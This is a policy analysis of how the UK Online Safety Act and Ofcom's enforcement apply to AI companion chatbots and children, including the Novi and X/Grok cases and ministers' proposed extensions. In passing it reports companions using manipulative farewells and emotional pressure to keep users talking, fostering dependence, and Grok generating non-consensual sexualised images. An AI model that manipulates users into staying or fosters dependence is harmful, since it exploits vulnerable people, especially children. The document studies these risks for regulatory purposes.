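The table compares a character that one user has published for others with a company's own companion, used in a private chat on a service without search or sharing. Children are assumed to be likely users of both. The entries on pressure and dependence are inferences from the Act's wording.

| Risk | Character published by another user | Company's own companion in a private chat |
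|---|---|---|
| Illegal encouragement of suicide or serious self-harm | Illegal content duties | Outside the Act |
| Legal content that promotes self-harm or an eating disorder | The provider must prevent children from encountering it | Outside the Act |
| Hateful or abusive replies | The provider must protect children in age groups at risk | Outside the Act |
| Sexual roleplay in text | Covered only if the provider identifies it as non-designated content | Outside the Act |
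| Pornographic images or audio | Children's safety duties, including age checks | Part 5 age checks |
| Emotional pressure to stay | Arguably non-designated content | Outside the Act |
| Dependence that builds through harmless replies | Probably not covered | Outside the Act |

For a published character, the Act's protection weakens further down the table, apart from the entry on pornography.

The Act covers sexual roleplay unevenly. A companion that sends a 15-year-old one pornographic picture falls under Part 5, but months of explicit written roleplay might not create any duties for its provider. Ofcom's *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA* (2026) mentions a government plan to keep under-18s off chatbots that "primarily offer sexualised content". The plan might not cover a general assistant that also does sexual roleplay, depending on how ministers define "primarily".

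The children's safety duties do not protect adults who become dependent on an AI companion, although much of the experimental evidence comes from adults.

### Whether non-designated content could cover dependence

One could reasonably argue that some of what companions produce is non-designated content, the Act's category for content that it does not list but that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children.

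Section 234 of the Act defines harm as physical or psychological, and Ofcom's *Call for evidence* (2026) for its report on harmful content asked about both. The definition also covers harm from the way content reaches someone, including when one person receives it repeatedly. Ofcom has already counted depression content as non-designated content partly for that reason. A provider or Ofcom could describe a similar kind of content, such as replies that make a child feel responsible for a chatbot's feelings.

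This works best for manipulative farewells. The Harvard team identified and counted them, so a provider could write a rule against them and measure how often its characters break it. It would also work for a character that tells a child every night that nobody else cares, because anyone reading the transcript could see what was wrong.

The argument is much weaker when the replies are harmless. Suppose two 13-year-olds read the same message, "I'm always here if you want to talk". One reads it after a bad day and feels better. The other reads it every night for six months and gradually stops ringing her friends. Any category of content broad enough to include the second girl's messages would also include many kind and useful ones. The second girl's problem is the amount of time she spends with the companion and what she has given up for it.

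It is also unclear whether AI companions meet the Act's threshold of significant harm to "an appreciable number" of children, a phrase the Act doesn't define. About 7% of online children use chatbots for company, which is about 560,000 children if the UK has roughly eight million aged 8 to 17 and nearly all of them are online. If, hypothetically, one in 100 of these suffered significant psychological harm, that would be 5,600 children, which might well count as an appreciable number. Nobody has measured the true rate, and experiments on how long adults keep typing can't be used to estimate it.

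The Act's duties on design might instead require a provider to address heavy use by children. The children's risk assessment has to cover features that affect how much children use a service, which plausibly include memory, constant availability and prompts to return. Section 12 requires providers to take proportionate measures to manage the risks that the assessment identifies. This could mean that a provider has to treat heavy use as a risk in itself, or only as something that exposes children to more harmful content. On the second, narrower reading, there is no risk to manage if the content is harmless. That reading seems to fit the Act better, since the assessment is built around kinds of content, but a court could reasonably prefer the broader one.

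Even the generous reading applies only to services with Part 3 duties. It could help a child on Character.AI, but if Taylor Wessing is right about Replika, it would not help a child with a private companion on that app. Both apps produced manipulative farewells at fairly similar rates in the Harvard tests.

A careful provider of a covered service should therefore treat emotional pressure as non-designated content now and record its reasons. It should also measure heavy use and offer breaks or suggest human help, even before it is clear whether the Act requires these steps.

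### The case against restricting companions

Some people worry that restrictions would take support away from children who have little else. The possible benefits of companions that AIBM lists include round-the-clock support without judgement, practice at social skills and relief from loneliness. It also lists risks such as displaced friendships and emotional dependence. Internet Matters found that 16% of vulnerable children used chatbots because they wanted a friend, and that 15% of all child users would rather talk to a chatbot than a real person.

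Those figures can support either side. A child who prefers a chatbot may have found a safe place to talk, or may be getting less and less practice with people. The children who would lose the most from a ban are probably also those most at risk from a manipulative companion. Following isolated children for a year or more, some with access to a companion and some without, would help show which effect is larger. Until then, it would be rash to claim that lonely children would lose nothing from a ban.

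The objection is much stronger against removing companions altogether than against changing how they work. Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in the Harvard tests, so a company can evidently build a chatbot that doesn't manipulate users when they try to leave. A lonely child would probably lose little if other companions stopped using these farewells too, though their absence doesn't make Flourish suitable for children.

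### Content or design

Critics of the Act's approach say it has the wrong focus. In *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, the law firm Katten asks whether a law designed mainly for user-generated content can deal with AI-generated abuse or whether new legislation is needed. It reports a widespread view that preventing such abuse means acting earlier, on the design of systems. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from the US state of Virginia, goes further by attributing the risks to the underlying technology and to design features such as sycophancy, whatever a company calls its product. It sees no useful policy distinction between companions and other chatbots used for companionship.

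That argument is persuasive about dependence, because a pupil can become attached to a homework assistant. It is less persuasive about rates of harm, because the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found companions riskier than general assistants. Rules based on features could address both points.

Others think the Act already allows for this. Jeremy Wright, who was culture secretary when the government published its plans for the law, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 that the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. At the same session, Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law who helped develop the duty of care behind the Act, defended the focus on how companies design their services, which they control. She said Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks.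 Only an uncorrected transcript of the session is available.

They were talking about online services generally, not chatbots. But if Woods is right about the codes, Ofcom is unlikely to limit what a companion remembers or how it says goodbye without clearer instructions from Parliament.

Diciu reported for LBC that the government's consultation on online safety would examine "emotionally dependent relationships" with chatbots as one of the risks to children. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a later consultation on 8 December 2026, but it concerns illegal content, and an AI companion can make a child dependent without producing illegal content.

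## What Ofcom can do now and what it has signalled

Ofcom can act against a chatbot provider only for breaking a duty the provider already has. On a platform of user-made characters, the breach could be anything from a careless risk assessment to missing age checks. The provider of a private companion that makes sexual images has little more than the age-check duty, and the provider of a private text-only companion has no duties.

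### How an investigation works

An investigation normally goes through these steps:

1. Ofcom asks the company for information. Its formal requests are legally binding, and the company must answer accurately, completely and on time. Ofcom can send them before or after it opens a case.
2. Ofcom opens the investigation and publishes a notice naming the service and the duties in question.
3. If the evidence gives it reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the Act, Ofcom issues a provisional notice of contravention with its reasons.
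4. The company responds. Lawyers call this making representations.
5. Ofcom makes a final decision. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to take specific steps and fine it.
6. In the most serious cases of continuing breach, Ofcom can ask a court to make other businesses cut the service off.

A case against AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, shows the steps in practice. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* (2025) began on 30 July, days after the age-check duty took effect. AVS didn't answer an information request, so in late August Ofcom added that failure to the case. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, Ofcom issued its provisional notice in October and gave AVS 20 working days to respond.

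On 3 December Ofcom fined AVS £1 million. The company had introduced a form of age verification, but Ofcom didn't consider it highly effective. It gave AVS 72 hours to introduce a highly effective method or pay £1,000 a day.

Other cases have taken longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of fapello.com's compliance* (2025) and Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Xgroovy[dot]com's compliance* (2025) also concerned age checks for pornography.

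| Service | Case opened | Position | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVS Group's sites | 30 July 2025 | Final decision on 3 December 2025 | 4 months |
| Fapello | 19 November 2025 | Closed on 18 August 2026, after a final decision | 9 months |
| Xgroovy | 10 September 2025 | Closed on 30 September 2026 | Nearly 13 months |
| X | 12 January 2026 | No provisional notice by 14 October 2026 | 9 months at that point |

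A case about how a companion's replies affect children would probably take more than a year, because it would be much harder to prove than a case about whether a pornography site checks ages.

Ofcom can also get results without a full investigation. In 2025 it reviewed 104 risk assessments and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns. All 11 submitted revised assessments or more information. Ofcom thought Snapchat's first revision still understated how likely illegal content was, so it put the company through "compliance remediation", a last chance to improve before formal action. Snapchat then raised its risk ratings, which means it must adopt more safety measures.

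This route could suit companion platforms well, because Ofcom can challenge a low risk rating without first proving that a child came to harm.

### Fines

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The 10% limit applies to companies with qualifying revenue above £180 million, so one with £2 billion could be fined up to £200 million. A start-up with £5 million could in theory be fined up to £18 million, more than three times its revenue.

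The fines so far have been much smaller. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring an information request.

Collecting the fines is a bigger problem. Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in a follow-up letter on the *Online Safety Act* on 6 October 2026 that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total.

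Griffiths said that most of Ofcom's early cases involved small services based overseas. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. Otherwise it may need a foreign court to recognise the judgment, and some providers have set themselves up in countries where it is hard to find out who owns them. Ofcom expects larger companies to pay.

An Ofcom case can protect children even if the company doesn't pay the fine. The site that Ofcom fined in September, for example, did introduce age checks. But the threat of a fine probably worries a company like Snap more than a companion start-up with no UK office.

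### Court orders

A court can order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it in the UK. The order must be appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom has described blocking as a significant intervention that it is unlikely to seek routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression.

Griffiths' letter also sets out gaps in these powers:

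- Ofcom can start the court process only while the breach continues.
- It cannot get an order just because a company hasn't paid its fine.
- An interim order, meant for urgent cases, requires nearly as much evidence as a full one.

If Ofcom opens a case against an overseas companion app and the app then blocks UK visitors, the breach has ended and Ofcom can't seek an order, even though the company could lift the block a month later. Ofcom has suggested that the committee consider changes to close these gaps, along with a new power to make a company act immediately in urgent cases. Those changes would need legislation.

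### The Novi case

On 15 January 2026 Ofcom opened its investigation into Novi, the company behind the AI character site Joi.com. The case was part of a wider programme on age checks, which began in January 2025 with services that publish their own pornography. Ofcom extended the programme that July to services that allow users' pornographic content.

Ofcom was concerned that Novi might not have had highly effective age assurance to keep children away from pornography, and that it might not have carried out and recorded a children's access assessment. The second failure would be more basic, because a provider that has never checked whether children use its service is unlikely to have assessed the risks to them.

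The notice opening the case does not mention emotional dependence, manipulation or sexual roleplay in text. Ofcom called Joi.com a companion service in its announcement, but was investigating the site much as it would any other site with pornography.

Novi had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, of whom between 100,000 and 300,000 (about 1.5% to 4.6%) were in the UK. It could have left the UK and lost few of its users, but it stayed and introduced age checks. According to Reed Smith's record, Ofcom then closed the case without deciding whether the company had complied.

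Ofcom got the age checks without having to prove a breach, which is a good outcome for children in the UK. But other companion providers have no decision to learn from. They know that Ofcom will investigate a companion site over age checks, but not which feature made Joi.com a user-to-user service or what Ofcom would consider an adequate risk assessment for such a service.

### X and Grok

The X case began with reports that people were using Grok to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom welcomed this but kept the case open.

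The investigation originally covered X's duties on illegal content and the protection of children. Ofcom narrowed it on 14 October. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults. X fixed the problem when Ofcom raised it. The fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case.

Ofcom then set aside the duties to assess risks to children and protect them, and the related duties on reporting and complaints. It made no findings on these duties and may return to them if new information emerges. It is now focusing on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, and aims to publish another update before the end of 2026.

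The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. A decision is probably further off than that suggests, since Ofcom said in the October update that it was still gathering evidence and hadn't decided whether there were grounds for a provisional notice.

The same article, citing Reuters, reported that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. If so, X's January measures did not fully work. The article also reported that Ofcom had disclosed new restrictions on Grok, so Grok may no longer behave this way.

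The narrower case could still show what Ofcom expects of a social network with a built-in image generator, for instance how the network should have assessed the risk before launch. The case is unlikely to settle how the children's duties apply to a chatbot.

Ofcom could not treat the standalone Grok service in the same way, because Part 3 does not cover images that users make there and keep private. In February, Ofcom was considering a case against xAI over age checks for pornography. That case would cover children's access to pornographic images, but not an adult making a fake nude of a colleague.

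Other laws do cover the colleague's situation. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one to be created, so whoever typed the request may have committed an offence. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is also investigating X and xAI over how they developed and deployed Grok.

These investigations will not quickly help someone whose picture is already circulating. Ofcom advises people to report it to the platform first. Under-18s can also use the Report Remove service, and adults can contact the Revenge Porn Helpline. Anyone can report suspected child sexual abuse material anonymously to the Internet Watch Foundation.

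### What Ofcom said in November 2026

Ofcom's summaries of its November publications, the news release and *Artificial Intimacy*, announce no rule, consultation or investigation. The account of both by Children of the Digital Age doesn't mention any next steps by Ofcom either.

Ofcom's firmer statements are in its AI plan for 2026/27, published in June, and in announcements about particular projects. The table separates Ofcom's commitments from what it has only said might happen.

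| Step | How firm it is | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Examine what companions mean for online safety | Commitment, at least partly met by *Artificial Intimacy* | November 2026 |
| Research how language affects trust in chatbots | Commitment | 2026/27 |
| Make sure services with AI tools covered by the Act know their duties | Commitment | Continuing |
| Test four chatbots using fictional child and adult accounts | Planned | Finish by the end of 2026, publish soon after |
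| Publish a revised Children's Register of Risks | Planned | By January 2027 |
| Give a further update on X | Aim | By the end of 2026 |
| Investigate or take other action over AI-related harm | Depends on finding that a service has broken the Act | No date |
| Use new duties and powers over AI services | Ofcom is preparing for them, but they depend on ministers | No date in the plan |
| Support audits of AI systems against regulatory requirements | Possibility | No date |

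In its plan, Ofcom commits to examining AI companions but not, so far, to restricting them. The plan does not include a code measure on companions, a limit on how long children can use them or a rule against manipulative farewells.

The chatbot tests are probably the most important item for providers because they cover four named products, including ChatGPT and Talkie, whereas the November survey covers chatbots as a group. If one of these products gave a fictional 14-year-old instructions for self-harm, Ofcom would have a specific reply to ask the company about, though it would still have to establish that the Act covered that reply.

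### How research can become regulation

Ofcom has several ways to use its research without a new Act of Parliament, and they differ greatly in speed and legal force.

| Route | What it can achieve | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Evidence about one company | Weeks |
| Review of a risk assessment | Higher risk ratings and more safety measures | Less than a year for Snapchat |
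| Revised risk guidance | Better evidence that providers should use in their assessments | About three months from the October 2026 report to the planned new Register |
| New code measures | New recommended ways to comply | 15 to 20 months from consultation |
| Statutory report on harmful content | Recommendations to ministers | At least one every three years |
| Media literacy work | Public understanding and better product design, with no legal duty | The current research is part of the 2026/27 plan |

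**Information requests** are Ofcom's fastest tool. It sent its first binding requests to X within about a week of opening the case. After the chatbot tests, it could ask a regulated platform how many children use its most popular characters, or how often its filter fails. A company that answered falsely or didn't answer could be fined for that alone.

**Risk guidance** is Ofcom's next opportunity to address companions. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) reports that Ofcom plans to publish the revised Children's Register by January 2027. Ofcom hasn't promised a section on companions, but if it includes one, a provider of user-made characters would find it hard to justify a risk assessment that ignored the evidence. If Ofcom also made a significant change to the risk profiles, providers would have to update their assessments.

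Code measures take much longer. The Additional Safety Measures should take effect in February 2027, almost 20 months after Ofcom began consulting on them. Ofcom took more than 16 of those months to announce the final rules. The measure on intimate images was faster but still took 15 months. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to prepare for it.

Ofcom's next known consultation on new measures is due in spring 2027 and will cover technology that proactively detects harmful content. If Ofcom included a measure on companions and took as long as it did over the main 2025 package, the measure would take effect around the end of 2028, about two years after the November survey.

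The nearest precedent for turning a discussion paper into a code measure is the deepfakes research behind the draft code on fraudulent advertising. The AI plan scheduled consultation on that code for summer 2026, when it would still be a draft.

**The statutory report** can lead to changes in the list of harmful content. Ofcom published its first one in October 2026, days before the Act's third anniversary. Its recommendation on body stigma and depression content will take effect only if ministers make the change. The next report is due in 2029, though Ofcom can publish one sooner.

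The report's main finding was that the share of children encountering harmful content hadn't changed significantly in the first nine months of the children's safety duties. EconoTimes points out that this measures how many children saw such content, not how often they saw it. A child who used to see self-harm posts every day and now sees one a month counts the same in both periods. Ofcom also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe, and children still reported that the content harmed their well-being.

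The finding provides no evidence that the duties have reduced the number of children affected, even though providers had been preparing for them since well before July 2025. It doesn't show that the duties have failed, though, because exposure might have risen without them.

Media literacy work has no legal force, but it may be Ofcom's only way to address private AI companions. A lesson on why a chatbot says it is lonely can help a child who uses Replika, whose provider may have no duties under the Act. But this approach relies on the child to resist a design that the company could change.

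### Whether Ofcom is too slow and too cautious

On 3 November 2026, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned four people who had worked on the Act. Two complaints about Ofcom came up, that it takes too long and that it interprets its powers too narrowly. The witnesses' remarks are in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript they hadn't yet had a chance to correct.

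Wright, the former culture secretary who said the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take, still supports the Act's basic approach. He thinks a fixed list of rules would be out of date almost as soon as it was written. He also suggested that a stable level of exposure might mean Ofcom was keeping pace with a growing number of harms.

Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, made a more specific criticism, saying Ofcom had told the Lords that platforms have no obligation to scan proactively for illegal content. Collins believes section 10 requires platforms to look for such content and act on it before anyone complains. He contrasted section 10 with a new Canadian law that expressly rules out a duty to scan.

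Ofcom's summary of the Act in its notice on the X case gives Collins some support. It describes a duty to take "proportionate measures to prevent" people from encountering the most serious illegal content, which is difficult if a company waits for complaints. But the word "proportionate" leaves open whether a small companion platform has to scan every reply.

*Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) quotes Ofcom's reply to the complaint about pace. Ofcom told the committee that it has to consult, base its decisions on robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond. It also said it was "committed to finding ways to work faster".

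Smith, who writes a blog on internet law, thinks this is a fair account of the constraints. Parliament required Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents, which was always likely to take years. Codes also have to be clear enough for providers to know what to do, and vague or excessive rules can lead companies to remove lawful speech. But Smith has long argued that the Act's foundations are defective, and he doubts that a list of amendments can fix them.

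Ofcom's reply is more convincing about codes than about investigations. A new code measure can affect thousands of services and millions of users, so people should have a chance to object to it. In an investigation, the company's right to respond needn't add much time. AVS had 20 working days to respond, in a case that took four months. Ofcom hadn't reached that stage with X after nine months. The evidence may well be complicated, but consultation can't explain the delay.

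Woods, the law professor at the same session, said it is hard to judge how well the system works because the codes came into force late and enforcement has only just begun. She also warned that replacing the Act with something entirely new would give companies a reason to stop complying with the current one.

The complaint that Ofcom reads the Act narrowly applies to only some companions. Even a bolder regulator couldn't impose safety duties on a private, text-only companion, because the Act's definitions exclude it. Ofcom is right that only government and Parliament can change that.

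Ofcom has more choice about platforms that host user-made characters. It could tell their providers to treat manipulative farewells as non-designated content, or to address features that keep children talking for hours. It could then investigate any provider that refused. The provider might win in court after Ofcom had spent a year or more on the case. But if Ofcom never tries, neither companies nor Parliament will find out whether the existing children's duties cover emotional pressure.

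## How ministers propose to widen the law

The current law doesn't let Ofcom impose duties on a private, text-only companion, so ministers have two plans to change it. The illegal content plan would make more AI services guard against illegal material, whatever the user's age. The under-18 plan would keep children away from romantic and sexual chatbot features and make chatbots give them regular breaks. Each plan relies on a different Act and has its own timetable.

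The table gives the status of each measure in early December 2026. "Power taken" means Parliament has allowed ministers to make rules on a subject, but ministers haven't yet made them.

| Measure | Status | Legal basis | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on chatbots that search, allow sharing or produce pornography | In force | Online Safety Act as passed in 2023 | – |
| Extending the Act to other AI services | Power taken | Section 216A | Progress report due by 31 December 2026 |
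| Illegal content duties for those services | Under consultation | Section 216A | Consultation closes on 26 January 2027, regulations planned for 2027 |
| Restricting children's access to online services and features | Power taken | Section 214A | First regulations, on social media, planned by the end of 2026 |
| Minimum age of 18 for romantic companions | Announced | Section 214A | Regulations promised by June 2027 |
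| Limits on intimate functionality for under-18s on other chatbots | Announced | Section 214A | Regulations promised by June 2027 |
| Regular breaks for under-18s | Announced | Probably section 214A | Regulations promised by July 2027 |
| Action on harmful mental health advice | Announced | Undecided | No date |
| Blocks on nude images on children's devices | Announced | Needs a new Act | No date |

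The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, gave ministers the power to require chatbots to protect users from illegal content. More than seven months later, ministers are still asking how to use that power. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) wrongly reported that the Act itself imposed the requirement on chatbots such as Grok.

### The power to bring in more AI services

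Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserted section 216A into the Online Safety Act. The new section lets ministers amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulations, but only to reduce the risks of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. It took effect at Royal Assent, which the law firm Osborne Clarke dates to 29 April 2026.

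Under section 216A, an AI service is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if most of its content comes from elsewhere. That includes companion apps, but also online word processors with writing assistants and shops' help bots, so how widely the law applies depends heavily on the exemptions.

The regulations could:

- make providers assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, handle reports and complaints, and keep records;
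- make them report AI-generated child sexual abuse material;
- apply the Act's rules on fraudulent advertising to them;
- let Ofcom demand information from them, fine them and charge them fees;
- exempt some kinds of service, or set a threshold that a service must reach before the duties apply.

Ministers could impose some stricter duties on AI providers than on social networks. Certain existing duties cover only priority offences, but ministers could require AI providers to tackle all illegal content. They could also rewrite the Act's provisions on bots and automated tools, which would let them decide whose intention counts when a harmless character starts encouraging self-harm on its own.

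Ministers can't use section 216A to change section 234, which defines harm. If the regulations cover services based abroad, they must include tests of UK links equivalent to the existing ones. Both Houses of Parliament must also approve a draft of the regulations under the affirmative procedure. MPs and peers can accept or reject the draft but normally can't amend it. An MP who supports duties on image generators but dislikes an exemption for small companies in the same draft would have to vote for both or neither.

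The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) accepts that section 216A is a Henry VIII power, meaning a power to change an Act through regulations. It argues that waiting for another suitable bill would take too long and that chatbots need duties tailored to how they work. It adds that evidence on which duties would be effective wasn't yet available.

A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to ministers using such wide powers for this purpose. The objection is stronger as a warning about exemptions and thresholds than about censorship, because the power covers only content that is already illegal. A minister could give in to lobbying over exemptions and thresholds, and Parliament would have only one vote on the whole package.

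Section 249 requires ministers to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have laid draft regulations by then. They plan to lay the regulations in 2027, so they must make that report, and the consultation doesn't replace it.

### The consultation of 8 December 2026

Ministers have opened a consultation titled "AI chatbots: closing gaps and updating the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties". According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), they are asking how, rather than whether, to close the gaps, and propose a new category of AI service that Ofcom would oversee. The consultation is open for seven weeks, until 26 January 2027.

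The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport says the present test, which depends on whether a chatbot offers searching or sharing, can give users of two equally risky chatbots different protections. In its consultation, the department asks which services the law should cover and what they should have to do. It considers image, video and audio generators, as well as agents, which are tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds code generators to the list.

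The risks differ between these tools. The examples below are illustrations, not cases from the consultation.

| Service | What the new duties might address |
|---|---|
| Private companion | It encourages a user to take their own life |
| Image or video generator | It makes a nude picture of a user's classmate |
| Audio generator | It imitates a woman's voice so that a fraudster can ask her parents for money |
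| Agent | It finds people selling concert tickets and sends each of them a fake payment link |

An AI agent may help commit a crime without writing anything illegal in itself. Ministers would therefore need the part of section 216A on using AI services for priority offences, as well as the part on illegal content.

The News International reports that ministers are considering targeted exemptions. The *Delegated powers memorandum* says that regulations could exempt particular types of service or set threshold conditions. A threshold based on user numbers would be a poor choice if it exempted small companion and image apps, since a tool for making fake nudes can do serious damage in a school even if only a few dozen people use it. It would be safer to exempt services by what they do, such as translating documents or answering questions about deliveries.

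The maximum fines would be the same as under the existing duties, but enforcement may not start for some time. Ministers may wait for Ofcom to write a code before bringing the new duties into force, as they did with the original duties. If Ofcom began consulting in mid-2027 and the code took as long as recent code measures, the duties would take effect in autumn 2028 at the earliest.

### Why the children's safety duties would not follow

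Ian Murray, the online safety minister, said when he launched the consultation that parents shouldn't have to wonder what a chatbot is telling their child in private. But much of what would worry a parent is legal. The new duties would cover a companion that illegally encouraged a 14-year-old to kill herself, but not one that praised her for skipping lunch, told her every night that nothing would get better or made her feel guilty for logging off.

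The children's safety duties deal with legal content, and section 216A doesn't include them among the duties ministers can impose. Ministers could try to impose them indirectly by adding AI services to the definition of a user-to-user service, which would normally trigger the children's duties for any service children are likely to use. But regulations under section 216A must serve its purposes, which concern crime, so ministers would probably have to exclude the children's duties or risk losing in court. Creating a separate category of AI service avoids this problem.

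In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government's full response to an earlier consultation, said that the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most, and that those services must act on content harmful to children as well as illegal content. The services do have those duties, but many of their private replies aren't regulated content.

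Section 216A could also close part of that gap, because its definition of an AI service is wide enough to include general assistants that the Act already covers. Regulations could make an assistant's provider responsible for illegal replies that involve no searching or sharing. But the reply about skipping lunch would remain unregulated on the assistant, as it would on the private companion.

### The plan for under-18s

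Ministers announced the under-18 plan on 15 June 2026, along with a ban on social media for under-16s. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), "romantic companion" chatbots would have a minimum age of 18. Other chatbots would have to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s.

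That month, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published more detail in a progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). Under the plan, children could still use general-purpose chatbots without an age check, but anyone who wanted sexually explicit features would have to prove they were over 18. The statement doesn't define intimate functionality, and the government's descriptions of the plan vary.

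| Source | Chatbots closed to under-18s | Features restricted on other chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Those "designed to simulate sexual relationships or roleplay" | "Similar intimate functionalities" |
| Progress statement, foreword | – | Those "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction" |
| Progress statement, introduction | Those that "primarily offer sexualised content" | Those that enable "sexually explicit or sexual role-playing content" |
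| Progress statement, chapter on chatbots | Those "whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships" | Those that "enable sexually explicit interaction" |

These differences could decide whether the rules cover a product. Suppose a general assistant has no erotic mode but will join in a sexual roleplay if a user asks. The foreword's wording might leave it out because nobody "specifically designed" it for that, but the other wording would include it because it does "enable" the roleplay.

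All the versions would probably cover written roleplay, because the progress statement describes romantic companion apps as generating unsuitable content "in text, images, audio or video". This would be a large change from Part 5, which excludes text.

The legal basis is section 214A of the Online Safety Act, inserted by section 70 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. Ministers can use it to make providers of specified internet services prevent or restrict children's access to a service or to certain functionalities, in order to protect children from a risk of harm. The harm needn't come from illegal content, and the section refers to "internet services" in general, so it can reach a private companion that has no duties under the Act today. Because the power is over access, it wouldn't by itself make a provider assess the conversations that children could still have.

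The law sets no firm deadline for the companion rules. Section 71 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* requires ministers to lay the "first regulations" within 12 months of their progress statement. They plan to meet that deadline with the social media rules, which they intend to lay by the end of 2026 and bring into effect in spring 2027. Once those are laid, the statutory deadline no longer applies to chatbots, and the companion rules depend on a promise to lay further regulations within 12 months of the June statement. Both Houses would have to approve these as well.

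Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, notes that none of the chatbot measures has a commencement date. They may not start with the social media ban in spring 2027.

Responsibility for the plan has since moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, under a new secretary of state, Lisa Nandy. Ministers don't appear to have dropped it. The department's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, still includes questions about chatbots and mandatory breaks.

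Nandy has also announced a new law to make major technology companies build protections against nude images into children's devices, as Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records. She told MPs on 8 September that apps used by children would also have to stop children viewing or sharing nudity. That could affect companions that generate images, but not text-only ones. She said the government would reconsider the need for the device law if companies solved the problem first.

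### Breaks and mental health advice

The July response says chatbots will have to introduce regular breaks for all under-18s, because some children may become emotionally attached or spend too long talking. MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026) reported the decision on 15 July. An expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner will advise on how frequent and how long the breaks should be. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt from the measures for under-18s, and later regulations will define which chatbots the rules cover.

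The proposal for breaks is the only firm one in either plan that deals directly with dependence. Most sessions on companion platforms are short, so a break after, say, 45 minutes would mainly affect the small group who talk for hours, who are the children ministers are worried about. But a child could move to another app when the first one stopped, and ten short sessions spread over an evening might never trigger a break.

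It is also unclear how the provider of a general-purpose chatbot would identify which users to interrupt. According to the June statement, children will be able to use these chatbots without an age check, but a provider can't give breaks to under-18s without some idea of who they are. It could estimate age from how people use the service, but it would miss some children. It could instead interrupt everyone who hasn't proved they are an adult, and most adults would probably rather click through a break than upload a passport.

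On mental health, ministers say they will consider every option for chatbots that give children harmful advice, including keeping children off certain services if other safeguards aren't enough. Kendall had already told MPs in June, when she was technology secretary, that there were serious concerns about therapy apps (*Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can already act on chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. It is less clear what ministers would do about a companion that makes no medical claims but talks with a depressed teenager every night.

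### What would change for the private companion and standalone Grok

The provider of the private, text-only companion from the earlier cases would have duties under the Act for the first time. It would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal replies, such as encouragement of suicide. If the companion were mainly for sexual roleplay, the provider would have to keep out under-18s. If it were a friendship app, the provider could admit them but would have to restrict sexual features and give them breaks. The provider still wouldn't have to protect them from legal content about self-harm or eating disorders.

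The provider of standalone Grok would become responsible for illegal images that a user makes and keeps private, including intimate images of real people and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom could then investigate the creation of these images, which it said in February it couldn't do. It presumably couldn't use the new duties to punish failures that happened before they took effect. Under-18s would also get breaks and lose access to sexual roleplay in text.

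Both results assume that ministers adopt the plans broadly as described and that neither service qualifies for an exemption.

### How to define intimate functionality

McStay, who chaired the IEEE working group on AI that imitates empathy, argues in Tech Policy Press that a rule about romance would miss most of how teenagers use AI companions. His survey with Bakir screened 1,279 UK teenagers and found that about 79% had used an AI companion. Of these users, 78% said they used ChatGPT. The most common reason for using a companion was advice, and only about 5% cited romance or sex. About 7% were withdrawing into relationships with AI companions.

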